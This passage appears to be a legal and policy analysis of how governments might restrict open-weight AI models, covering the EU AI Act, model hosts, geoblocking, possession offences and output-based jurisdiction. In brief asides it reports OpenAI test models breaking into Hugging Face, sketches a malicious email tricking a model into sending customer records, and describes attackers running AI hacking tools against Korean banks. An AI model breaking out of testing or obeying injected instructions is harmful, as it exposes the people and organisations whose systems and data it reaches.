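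Lawmakers left these powers in place when they amended the act in 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse, starting December 2, 2026.

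The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. More than 30 providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *When "Unreleased AI Models" Come into Legal View* (Zhang, 2026). The Commission did not publish a full list of recipients, so outsiders could not tell whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba had received a request.

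*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins. Both companies run their models on their own servers and have large European businesses, so they have good reason to answer. A request to a developer that releases its weights openly and has no European office would be a better test of the AI Act's reach.

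The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three civil society groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to check the computing power and test results that providers report, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

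The Commission has five years to fine a provider. Under draft rules from October 2026, certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A developer that ignores the Commission today could still face a penalty after it opens a European office in 2030.

### Withdrawing a file that people already have

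Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission can negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

Article 3 defines withdrawal as stopping an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Neither definition mentions models, so the Commission would have to apply them to weights by analogy.

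If Moonshot were ordered to withdraw K3, it could delete its download pages or ask the hosts to refuse European visitors, and stop selling access to K3 in Europe. To recall K3, Moonshot would have to ask everyone in Europe who had downloaded the file to delete it, and it has no list of those people.

The licence may also prevent a developer from cancelling users' rights to a model. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is expressly irrevocable, so it couldn't cancel those rights even if the Commission asked it to. The EU's exemption encourages such licences, because a developer qualifies only if users are free to pass the model on.

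An order to Moonshot would not bind a European company that already ran K3 on its own servers. National authorities could act against that company's product if it broke the rules for AI systems, but many were not ready. Yicai (2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the point of contact. Many large companies would probably drop K3 anyway after a public withdrawal, since their lawyers and customers would ask about it, but fraudsters would keep using it.

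The Commission would have more influence before the upload, but the act does not require its approval for a release. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be before training starts. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Zhang considers this a serious gap, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt, and the guidelines do cover internal models that are essential to a service offered to others. Neither point helps much with a laboratory in Beijing that has no European customers and has not yet uploaded anything. It can plausibly say that it becomes a provider only when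 it publishes, and by the next day the weights may be on thousands of machines.

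## Hosts, blocking and possession

A government that can't make a foreign developer withdraw a model can still act against people and companies within its borders. It can order a host to stop serving the files, order internet providers and app stores to cut off access, or punish residents who keep a copy. These measures are easier to enforce than an order against a foreign developer, but the same file is usually available from another source.

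### The companies that store weights

Most people get open-weight models from a few large hosts. *Institutionalising open source* reports more than 2 million models on Hugging Face and around 170,000 on ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart, which Alibaba runs. Civitai, a smaller American site, specialises in image generators and the add-on files that let them reproduce a particular style or face.

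Hugging Face is based in New York and has a large office in Paris, so American and French officials can both reach its staff and money. Neither could expect Alibaba to take a model off its own hosting site, ModelScope. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, and developers there use ModelScope or mirror sites that copy Hugging Face's files. If Hugging Face had to drop Kimi K3, Americans could use ModelScope too.

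A host that has to remove a whole model family must also decide which models belong to it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face in March. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* reports over 200,000 by August and says Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the past year. Counts of derivatives depend heavily on uploaders naming the model they started from, so they miss copies that someone has renamed without disclosing the original.

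### How a host refuses a download

When someone downloads a model, a program on their computer asks the host for a list of files and fetches them one by one. The host can refuse in three ways.

In a takedown, the host disables the model's page, and later requests for the files return an error. Products that fetch the model each time they start will stop working unless their makers saved a copy. The host can also use the files' hashes to find and remove exact duplicates from other accounts.

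A gated download stays online, but the user has to log in, give some personal details and accept the developer's terms. The developer approves requests automatically or by hand. The download program has to send a token, a secret string tied to the approved account. Gating gives the developer a list of the people who downloaded the model from that page, but not of anyone they passed it to. Moonshot has no such list for K3.

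A host can geoblock a country by refusing visitors whose IP addresses belong to it. Developers can combine geoblocking with gating. Meta, for instance, has set the pages for some of its multimodal Llama models to refuse requests from the EU, in line with licences that exclude European users.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a peer-to-peer link to the whole set on 4chan.

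Meta sent takedown notices to hosts, including Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Under the American copyright law of 1998, the procedure works as follows:

1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice identifying the file.
2. If the host removes the file promptly, nobody can make it pay damages for the user's infringement.
3. The uploader can object. The host then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued.

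The host doesn't have to decide whether the owner's claim is valid, and has good reason not to try. This helped Meta, because its copyright was doubtful. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, consider it unlikely that weights qualify for copyright.

Meta's takedown notices had no effect on the peer-to-peer network, which had no host to receive them. By mid-March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published free software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, and hobbyists soon began sharing improvements. Businesses had no licence and mostly had to wait until July, when Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. After that, few people had reason to want the leaked version. The notices had slowed companies for four months but did little to stop anyone willing to ignore Meta's terms.

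### What hosts already owe

American hosts have few legal duties regarding the models that users upload. Section 230, which protected Google in its dispute with Equustek, blocks most lawsuits against them, though it does not cover copyright claims or federal criminal charges. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover the models that produce them.

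The EU's Digital Services Act requires every host to let people report illegal content. A host is generally not liable for illegal uploads until it knows about them, and a detailed report can give it that knowledge. Illegal content means anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, so a file of weights could qualify. A music publisher might cite the Munich ruling on memorised lyrics and ask Hugging Face to remove a model that can recite its songs. Hosts don't have to search for such files.

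Under its own rules, a host can remove more than the law requires. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that Hugging Face had removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but left up similar ones of Joe Biden.

### Civitai leaves the UK

Civitai blocked UK visitors at the end of July 24, 2025, because of the Online Safety Act. *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, posted by Shakes Fist on the discussion site Slashdot, reproduces the company's announcement. Civitai said the act required two risk assessments, age checks and more moderation, among other things. It estimated that compliance would take hundreds of hours and cost tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. The maximum fine was £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever was higher, and managers could face criminal charges.

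Some of Civitai's announcement was exaggerated. "The moment a UK user can access our site, we're on the hook," the company wrote, although the act's test of "links" with the UK requires a little more than access. The recent penalty it cited, a £1.05 million fine for OnlyFans, was imposed under an older law on video-sharing sites. But Civitai was probably right that the act covered it. The company had already met with the Home Office several times.

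The act regulates what users post and see, and has no rule about model weights. Much of Civitai's content was pornographic, and British users lost access to its models only because they were on the same site as the pictures. They could still get the main image generators from Hugging Face. Compliance costs in the tens of thousands of dollars were enough to make Civitai block a country of nearly 70 million people. Some other small hosts will probably do the same if governments impose duties on them.

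Other sites have also blocked UK users. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* records that Ofcom approached 25 high-risk services in an enforcement programme it opened in September 2026, and several responded this way. Ofcom accepts blocking as an alternative to safety measures. ISPreview's *Popular image sharing site imgur.com blocks access to UK visitors* (2025) reports that when Imgur withdrew, the UK's data protection regulator pointed out that leaving doesn't cancel past breaches.

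A geoblock is also the most that Ofcom can demand. In May 2026 it fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000. The forum then closed a gap in its geoblock, and Ofcom (2026) announced in July that it had no options left under the act. It could not ask a court to make internet providers block the forum, because the forum was no longer breaking the rules and an unpaid fine isn't a ground for blocking. It also could not demand changes that would affect users in other countries. If Parliament put model hosts under similar rules, a host could comply by refusing British IP addresses, and people in Britain could still download the weights through a VPN.

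Payment companies had more effect on Civitai's models than the British government did. In May 2025 the site imposed a worldwide ban on models made to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors as well as new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had found more than 34,000 downloadable models made to produce images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. But users organised to save the banned models, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

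### The TikTok law as a template

Congress has already made hosts responsible for a Chinese product. The TikTok law of 2024 gave the app's owner, ByteDance, a deadline to sell. If it did not, no company could distribute or update TikTok for users in the United States through an app store, or provide internet hosting that made this possible. Companies that did so faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who got or kept the app through them, while users faced no penalty. With 170 million American users, the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

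In response to the threat, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores as soon as the deadline passed in January 2025, and the service briefly went offline. President Trump then declined to enforce the law. Apple and Google still waited until February to restore the app, after the Justice Department had assured them in writing that they would not be punished. ByteDance handed control of the American app to a joint venture in January 2026.

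An American host would respond in much the same way to a similar law on Chinese models. If 10,000 people had downloaded K3 from the host, the same formula would allow a penalty of $50 million. But Congress would have to write a new law, because the TikTok law applies to apps and websites on which users have accounts and share content, and doesn't cover weights.

The new law would be harder to defend than the TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld mainly because the app could send China a great deal of data about Americans. A model on an American company's own computer needn't send anything to anyone. If weights count as speech at all, the government would have to point to other dangers, such as hidden flaws or the model's skill at hacking, and persuade a court that the law reduced them.

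Cutting off suppliers would also affect K3 differently. TikTok can't run without its servers and soon goes out of date without updates, so losing its suppliers would eventually have stopped the app on every American phone. Copies of K3 that people have already downloaded would keep working, because they don't need the developer's servers or updates.

### Making American companies liable for Chinese models

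In 2025 the White House considered a milder measure, an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who wanted to protect innovation stopped both plans, but that support for restrictions was growing again in July 2026, after Moonshot announced K3.

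In August the White House's framework for cooperating with developers before they release a model stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that limits on Chinese models were being discussed separately. In early September Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) stated that the administration was reportedly weighing the liability order again. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

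Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models so far concerns the government's own purchases and systems, and thinks a ban on downloads might be unlawful. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). A November 20 report by two House committee chairmen proposed going a little further. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists its main recommendations, which include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The report also calls for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product.

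The effect of a liability order would depend on what "host" means. Hugging Face stores files for other people to run, while cloud companies run models on their own servers and sell access. If a cloud company ran K3 for a bank, and a malicious email tricked the model into sending customer records to a stranger, the cloud company could reasonably share the loss because it operated the system that failed. But if the bank had downloaded K3 from Hugging Face and run it on its own machines, Hugging Face would know nothing about the system and have no way to make it safer. If it were liable for every such installation, it would probably remove Chinese models altogether.

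Cloud companies might do so as well, because no one could honestly guarantee that a model is secure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) itself warns in the November report that ordinary evaluations may miss ways in which Chinese models behave differently. A large cloud company might insure against the risk or charge more. Losing the American cloud companies would matter a good deal for K3, which few customers can run themselves, but hardly at all for a model that fits on a laptop.

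Moonshot seeks some control over the same cloud companies through K3's licence, which, according to Sharma, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. The clause depends partly on a copyright that may not exist, but Moonshot can at least see which big companies are selling K3. The clause could also help the US government restrict hosting of K3. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could not lawfully sign the agreement and would have to choose between dropping K3 and breaching its licence, though the downloaded files would still work.

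### DeepSeek's app in Italy and Germany

App stores are another place to intervene. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The Chinese companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

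In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet the legal conditions for transferring German users' data to China, stop the transfers, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and Kamp had no power over its offices in China. On June 27 she reported the app as illegal content under the Digital Services Act to Apple and Google, which had substantial business at stake in Germany. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

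Neither regulator acted against the weights. DeepSeek had published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use it, and the model stayed on Hugging Face. This was consistent with the complaints, which concerned personal data going to China. A firm that ran R1 on its own server in Milan sent no data to China.

Blocking the weights through internet providers would be much cruder. Connections to Hugging Face are encrypted, so a provider can generally see that a customer is visiting the site but not which page. To block K3, it would have to block all of Hugging Face. China blocked the whole site in 2023. A European court would find such a block hard to justify if it had to weigh the benefit against the harm to lawful users.

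### How people respond to blocks

Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages provide the best measurements of what people do when a site blocks them. David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in American states with and without such laws. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied by blocking the state, had fallen by about 51%. Searches for the largest site that ignored the law had risen by about 48%, and searches for VPNs by about 24%. Searches aren't visits, and the percentages start from different totals, so they can't be added up to show how many people gave up. But they show that people both evaded the block and moved to a site that was still open.

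The UK's age checks began in July 2025, in the same week that Civitai left. Ofcom estimated that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the change to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Even at the peak, daily users were a small minority of British adults.

A geoblock probably works less well for model weights than for pornography, particularly when an unblocked host has the same file. Anybody who can install and run a model can install a VPN, and they need to get past the block only once to download the weights, whereas someone visiting a blocked website has to get past it every time.

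### Possession of tools for making abuse images

A government can make it illegal to possess a file, wherever the file came from. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would do this for AI tools that make sexual images of children. As introduced, the bill would make it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, adapt, supply or offer to supply a program or electronic file made or adapted to create such images. The bill had passed the House of Commons and was before the Lords by the end of 2025.

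Offenders often start with an openly available image generator and fine-tune it on pictures of abuse. This may produce a small add-on file that works only with the original model. The bill's wording would make only the add-on illegal, so artists could still legally use the original generator. The add-on would be illegal whether it came from a foreign host, a peer-to-peer network or the defendant's own computer.

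Several things make a possession offence workable here. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to keep such a file, so the law needs only narrow exceptions. Nearly every country already bans the images, so police forces can cooperate more easily. Police already search suspects' devices for illegal images and may find the tools there, along with the training pictures that show their purpose. The offence reaches only people whom the police find, but it still applies years after a host has deleted the file.

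General-purpose models can sometimes produce abuse images too, although their developers did not intend it. In November 2025 the British government proposed a different remedy for these models. It would let authorised developers and child protection groups test whether a model can produce such images, which testers could not do without legal risk while creating the images was a crime.

A ban on possessing K3 would raise harder problems. Companies and universities would have to delete a tool they had acquired legally and used for harmless work. The police couldn't find private copies without searching homes and offices, usually with no other reason for suspicion. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology from China, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The ban could have covered Americans who downloaded DeepSeek's models, but Congress hasn't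 passed the bill.

A law can instead punish possession for a criminal purpose. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to possess any article for use in fraud, and defines articles to include programs and electronic data. If country D in the test case were England, the police could charge the user with possessing the modified model before anyone in E lost money. The prosecution would have to prove that the user had the model for use in fraud, perhaps from its training data or a list of targets. Other people who had the original weights without such a purpose would not be committing this offence.

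### Whether bans push use out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves people to foreign providers and informal channels, where nobody can monitor them. It notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models at home, where no cloud company can see the use. It also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools.

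The survey is weaker support than it looks. It covered public AI tools in general, most of which run on their owners' servers, and it did not measure whether the bans had reduced use. Secretly asking a chatbot for help is also much easier for an employee than building a banned model into the company's products.

Ordinary businesses respond to fairly mild pressure because they have customers, lawyers and auditors. The House committees asked Airbnb and DoorDash for documents and learned from them how the companies used Chinese models. One person familiar with the administration's discussions told Axios that purchasing rules, threats and public campaigns were having a "slower and more durable" effect than a ban would. Companies also need something to switch to. Chinese models spread in the United States largely because they were cheap and good, and in September Congress advanced a bill to promote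 American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026)).

Pressure on lawful companies may be enough if the government fears that Chinese models contain hidden flaws, because it can find the banks, hospitals and power companies that would need to remove them, and most will obey. It achieves very little against criminals who use the models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A South Korean rule against hosting DeepSeek would have removed the model from the banks' own systems but would not have stopped the attacker from running a copy.

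## Where the outputs are used

Once a model has spread, only its users still make decisions about it, so a government can regulate how they use it regardless of where the file came from. This works well when the government knows who the users are and can fine them.

### Three places that "use" can mean

In the test case, the user runs the model in D, and people in E read the messages and lose their savings. The output arrives and causes harm in the same country here, but in other cases it can arrive in one country and cause harm in another.

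| Example | Where the model runs | Where someone uses the output | Where the harm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud in the test case | D | E | E |
| A recruiter in India uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Lyon and unfairly rejects a woman in Tunis | India | France | Tunisia |
| An AI system overheats a data centre in Singapore that holds a German hospital's records | Singapore | Singapore | Germany |

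A law can base its jurisdiction on any of these places. Indian authorities can inspect the recruiter's computers, and French authorities can put pressure on the company in Lyon that pays the recruiter. The person with a grievance lives in Tunisia, where the authorities probably have nobody to fine.

### The EU's rule on outputs

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the Union if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". It applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, not general-purpose models. Moonshot would not come under this rule by publishing Kimi K3, but the Indian recruiter would if it built a ranking tool on K3 and sent the results to Lyon.

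According to Recital 22, lawmakers were worried that a European company could send data to a foreign contractor, have it run a system that nobody had placed on the European market, and get the results back. Bartylla considers this the easier case, arguing that if supplying the system to the European company would have counted as placing it on the Union market, then the company's use of the results should count too.

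It is harder when a foreign company uses the system for its own purposes, for example when an American firm screens applicants at its headquarters for a job in Madrid. An obvious test is whether somebody in the EU is at risk, but Bartylla thinks this would cover too much. He proposes going through three questions in order:

1. Does the system control a physical place? If so, the output is used in that place. The cooling system in the table would fall outside the rule even though a German hospital suffered.
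2. Does another EU law already deal with similar risks? If so, that law's own reach decides. EU banking rules, for instance, leave out a foreign bank whose European customer approached it unprompted, so the bank's AI credit score for that customer would fall outside the rule too.
3. If neither applies, where is the affected person?

This is one scholar's proposal, and the Court of Justice could read the words more broadly.

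Lawyers also have to decide whether EU law applies only when the output was intended for use in the Union. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" there, but the binding article does not mention intention. The European Parliament wanted an intention requirement in the binding text, but the final negotiations moved it to the recital. Without such a requirement, a Brazilian firm that used AI to write a market study for a Brazilian client could come under EU law because the client forwarded the study to Berlin. If the requirement is too strict, foreign companies could avoid the law by never asking where their work will be used.

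Bartylla suggests that it should be enough for the deployer to know the output will be used in the EU. He would not expect the provider to know, since providers generally don't care what happens to an output. He would also excuse a provider that had done everything reasonable to keep its system's outputs out of Europe. This excuse matters for a company that publishes a whole system with open weights, because a warning and a licence term may be all it can do.

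Much of the rule's effect is still to come. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for hiring systems to December 2027, though the act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. If E were an EU country, that ban might cover the fraudster in D, but E would have to catch the fraudster first, and ordinary criminal law would then be enough. The Indian recruiter is easier to influence because it wants to keep its client in Lyon.

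### Deployers at home

A country can most easily enforce its law against deployers inside its own borders, and it often needs no special AI law to do so. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal did not need to know who had trained the model. An American lender that turns down an applicant must be able to give its main reasons, whether it used K3, Claude or a spreadsheet.

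Governments have even more control over their own offices. In early 2025 Texas, Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of the release of its R1 model. The defence act that President Trump signed that December required the Pentagon to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. It also restricted contractors from using such AI in their work for the department, with waivers for purposes such as research. The Senate's draft for the following year would extend this approach to its list of ten developers.

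These bans are easy to enforce. An IT department can search its computers for the app, a manager can discipline an employee who reinstalls it, and an agency can cancel a contract. Finding a DeepSeek model inside a contractor's product is harder, particularly if the contractor bought the product from someone else.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese developers of copying American models on a large scale through distillation. The US advisory states that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The House committees drew on the advisory in their report on Chinese models, but its recommendations do not restrict anyone's use of those models.

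The advisory also shows how little a country can do about outputs once they are abroad. Chinese developers used Claude's answers in China, where American agencies cannot stop them, so the agencies advised American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, subtly worsen the answers those accounts receive, and share information with each other.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they learned:

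- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. The public found out only after an independent developer recognised it.

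Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that, in the parts it covers, the committees do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. No general American law forbids private companies from running Chinese models.

The committees give several reasons why nobody knows how widely companies use Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are little help in measuring this use. A company can also build a renamed model into a product that other companies buy without learning where the model came from.

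The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models will be harder to remove because, unlike a radio on a cell tower, they don't stay where someone installed them.

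DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this comparison. The company thought it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch models almost immediately in most of its other uses. The committees also accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The remaining risks are that a model may behave badly in ways its users haven't noticed, and that switching may be costly if companies come to depend on it. The committees found that the Chinese military uses some of the same model families, but this is weak evidence of danger to an American company, because armies also use ordinary software such as Linux.

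According to Smalley, the report makes 12 recommendations. The proposed AI bill of materials addresses the tracing problem most directly. If Anysphere's customers had received one for Composer 2, they would have known about Moonshot from the start. But the list would be only as accurate as the information each supplier had received, and a supplier may have downloaded a renamed model itself. The proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure would probably not affect Airbnb's customer service.

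### The power behind the Kaspersky ban

The U.S. Commerce Department can already restrict foreign technology in private companies. Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019, lets the department block transactions in information and communications technology from a "foreign adversary" if they pose an undue or unacceptable risk. China and Russia are on the list of adversaries. The order defines a transaction to include installing or using the technology, so a company could be covered even if it paid nothing for the technology.

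The department first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It barred Kaspersky from making new sales in the United States from July 20 and from sending updates to existing customers from September 29. The ban also covered reselling the software and building it into other companies' products. People who kept using their existing copies faced no penalty.

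When Kaspersky closed its American business, its customers had good reason to switch because an antivirus program that gets no updates soon misses new threats. K3's users would not have that reason to switch.

A K3 order could still work against companies that sell products containing the model. Anysphere has customers, investors and an American address. The maximum civil penalty is more than $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The fixed sum would apply to a free download, since twice its value is zero.

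Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, thinks orders aimed at services and transactions have the best chance of surviving in court. An order against the file itself would face the exemption for informational materials in the 1977 emergency powers act, on which Executive Order 13873 rests. Commerce would also have to show that a foreign party still had an interest in the file, which raises the same doubts about ownership as the Tornado Cash case.

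The department's January 2025 rule under this power, on Chinese and Russian software in connected cars, exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. If Commerce applied the same wording to AI, a company could probably run an unmodified open model, but the rule would cover Composer 2, a private modification of Moonshot's model. Even an unmodified model might not be exempt, because the car rule's exemption requires human-readable source code, and weights are not human-readable.

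### When an answer needs an export licence

The law can control an output itself. American export rules cover technical information about weapons and certain other technologies regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. Asked plain questions, with no attempt to get around safeguards, every model produced information that the rules on military items probably control. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

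The exclusion for published information doesn't always cover a model's outputs. A model may combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and a private answer to one user isn't a publication. According to the article, when a user in a restricted country gets such an answer from an American company's chatbot, the company is the exporter because it decides who has access.

Whether an open-weight model's output is exported depends on where the user is. If an engineer in Ohio runs K3 on her own computer and emails an answer containing export-controlled information to a supplier in Shenzhen, she or her employer has exported it. Showing it to a Chinese colleague on a work visa would be a deemed export. But if the supplier downloads an American open-weight model and asks the same question in Shenzhen, the answer never crosses a border, and the developer did not send it and does not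 know it exists.

The State Department could argue that the developer exported the information by publishing the weights, since its exclusion for public information on military items is narrower than the Commerce Department's. The State Department would then have to show that the weights contain that information, much as a copyright owner has to show that they contain a copy of the work.

Even the engineer in Ohio would find the rules hard to follow. Classifying a single piece of information can take an expert hours, and the result may depend on the recipient's nationality. Defence companies and universities handle this by screening staff and logging who sees what. A company that runs its own model can do the same, but someone using K3 at home probably won't.

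### The South Korean bank attacks

South Korea had a strong claim over the people who broke into its banks in the autumn of 2026, but could not find them. The intrusions came to light on September 30. By October 14, the financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected.

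The computers and the customers were in South Korea, where breaking into a network is a crime, so the country could claim jurisdiction based on territory as well as effects. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. But the act's duties on AI businesses, and its fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), would do little to deter an intruder.

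The security firm CrowdStrike found that the attacker in the hacks of Korean financial firms had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool for testing a network's defences, running on a DeepSeek model. ARTEX is not an AI model itself and can work with several, including Claude and GPT, according to *ARTEX, Apparently Abused in Hacks of Korean Financial Firms, Is a Chinese AI Security Tool* (Jeong, 2026). Its developer responded to the news by adding a rule against malicious use, and later stopped publishing the code. Copies already in circulation still work, according to the Korean news site Newsway.

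The evidence about the attacker's identity was thin. The attacker had asked an AI tool to write a résumé, which may have been genuine, for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker had first entered a birth date that would have made the person 19. By October 8, the police had identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but most had been used to hide the attacker's tracks. The police were still considering whether one person or a group was responsible.

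Identifying the attacker might not be enough. China does not extradite its own citizens, so if the suspect is Chinese and stays in the country, only China can prosecute. South Korea could wait for the suspect to travel abroad, which occasionally works. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and sent him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets.

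The South Korean bank hacks are limited evidence about open weights, because the attacker may never have downloaded any. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller's online service, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). The reseller could then have closed the account if it had noticed the misuse, whereas an attacker running the model privately would have had no such account. South Korea would have needed cooperation from the reseller or the reseller's home country.

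Korean officials focused on the firms they had authority over. The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it had reviewed by October 8, and it plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable. The government is also considering relaxing a rule that separates banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI tools to find their own security weaknesses. Better defences protect banks wherever the attacker lives and whichever model the attacker uses.

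### Whether regulating use comes too late

Stout argues that governments should regulate access to a model's abilities because a company that sells access can see what its customers do. The Korean attacker's reseller fits this argument, but such companies miss much of what their customers do. Anthropic, for example, found that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The argument also does not cover people who run open weights themselves.

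A broader argument for regulating use is that a model's risks depend on what it is used for. Qwen can summarise a complaint about a holiday rental or help decide who gets a mortgage, and a regulator cannot tell from the weights which it will do. The deployer knows how the model will be used and can add human review or choose another model. Rules on use also avoid restricting researchers and hobbyists.

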